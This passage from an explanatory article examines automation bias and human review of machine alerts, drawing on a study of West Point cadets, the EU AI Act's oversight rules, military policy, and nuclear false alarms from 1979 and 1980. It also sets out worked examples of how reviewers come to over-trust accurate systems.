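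The paper also states that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust far more common than over-trust. This figure is doubtful because it seems to count everyone who kept their answer, including people who already agreed with the advice. The paper lists 229 rejections by the cadets in about 258 rounds with correct advice. The cadets got 77% right in practice, so they can't have disagreed with correct advice that often.

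The cadets' training may explain why bad advice misled them less often, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the comparison group. The gap remained in an analysis that adjusted for AI background and practice scores.

Both experiments may underestimate over-trust in real use, because participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice. An operator who sees the machine's label first may never form an independent opinion. The experiments also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning.

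### Why reviewers stop looking

Suppose a reviewer judges 95% of alerts correctly, whether the machine is right or wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 alerts as the machine improves.

| Alerts that are right | Wrong alerts she rejects | Right alerts she rejects | Share of her rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 990 | about 10 | about 50 | 84% |
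| 995 | about 5 | about 50 | 91% |

When the reviewer overrules the best machine, she is wrong nine times out of ten. If her employer tells her about these mistakes, she will learn to stop objecting. She is right 95% of the time, but a colleague who approves everything without looking is right 99.5% of the time, so a manager who only counts errors will prefer the colleague. She blocks about ten right actions for every wrong one, so her work is still worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

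The work is also monotonous. Only one alert in 200 is wrong, so at a minute per alert she will check for more than three hours, on average, before she reaches a wrong one. Experimental evidence is consistent with this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

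When nearly every alert is wrong, even a reviewer who is usually right can approve more false alerts than real ones. If only 5 alerts in 1,000 are right, a reviewer who judges both real and false alerts correctly 95% of the time will approve about 5 real ones and 50 false ones. A reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5% of the time but miss every real target.

### What the law requires of overseers

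Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design must enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

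The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, so the second check may catch fewer errors than expected.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act excludes military systems.

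Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. It also sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require information from a separate source. A company could claim to comply by giving someone a screen and a stop button, although a regulator could reply that this is not effective oversight.

Military rules are looser still. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. A 2025 draft text from the Geneva treaty talks contained a similar measure.

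### Making review more than a signature

Critics object that a reviewer without time or independent information adds a signature but no real check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute, and their screen showed them the computer's classification. The objection also applies to slower systems. According to Kahn and colleagues, American units using the Maven Smart System, software that helps find targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each target received about a hundredth as much human attention with Maven. The software may have mostly replaced searching and copying, in which case less judgement was lost than the figure suggests.

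A second source of information can make human review effective, as it did during an American false alarm in 1979. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) quotes an account of a 3 a.m. phone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the aide reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into NORAD's live display.

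In June 1980, a faulty chip replaced zeros with 2s in messages reporting the number of missiles launched. Commanders again called off the response when the warning sensors showed nothing.

When a warning system sounds an alarm, a second sensor that detects nothing can be strong evidence against a real attack. Suppose the system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a real attack happens on one day in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is about one in 100. If a separate sensor that detects 99% of attacks shows nothing, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the two sensors do not fail for the same reason.

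People still took some risky steps before the checks were complete. In 1979, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the outcome could have been worse if tensions had been higher or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

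Better displays can help too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A display could hide the machine's classification until the reviewer has given her own, which takes longer but gives her a chance to disagree.

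Managers can also check whether reviewers are paying attention by adding known errors to the work, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. Suppose a manager adds 50 deliberately wrong alerts to the 1,000 from the best machine in the table. The reviewer would then reject about 52 wrong alerts and 50 right ones, so just under half of her objections would be mistaken, compared with 91% without the added alerts.

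Training has to teach people both when to accept a machine's output and when to doubt it. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification, as Kahn and colleagues recount. The West Point results give some hope that people can learn this judgement. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly responded to the description.
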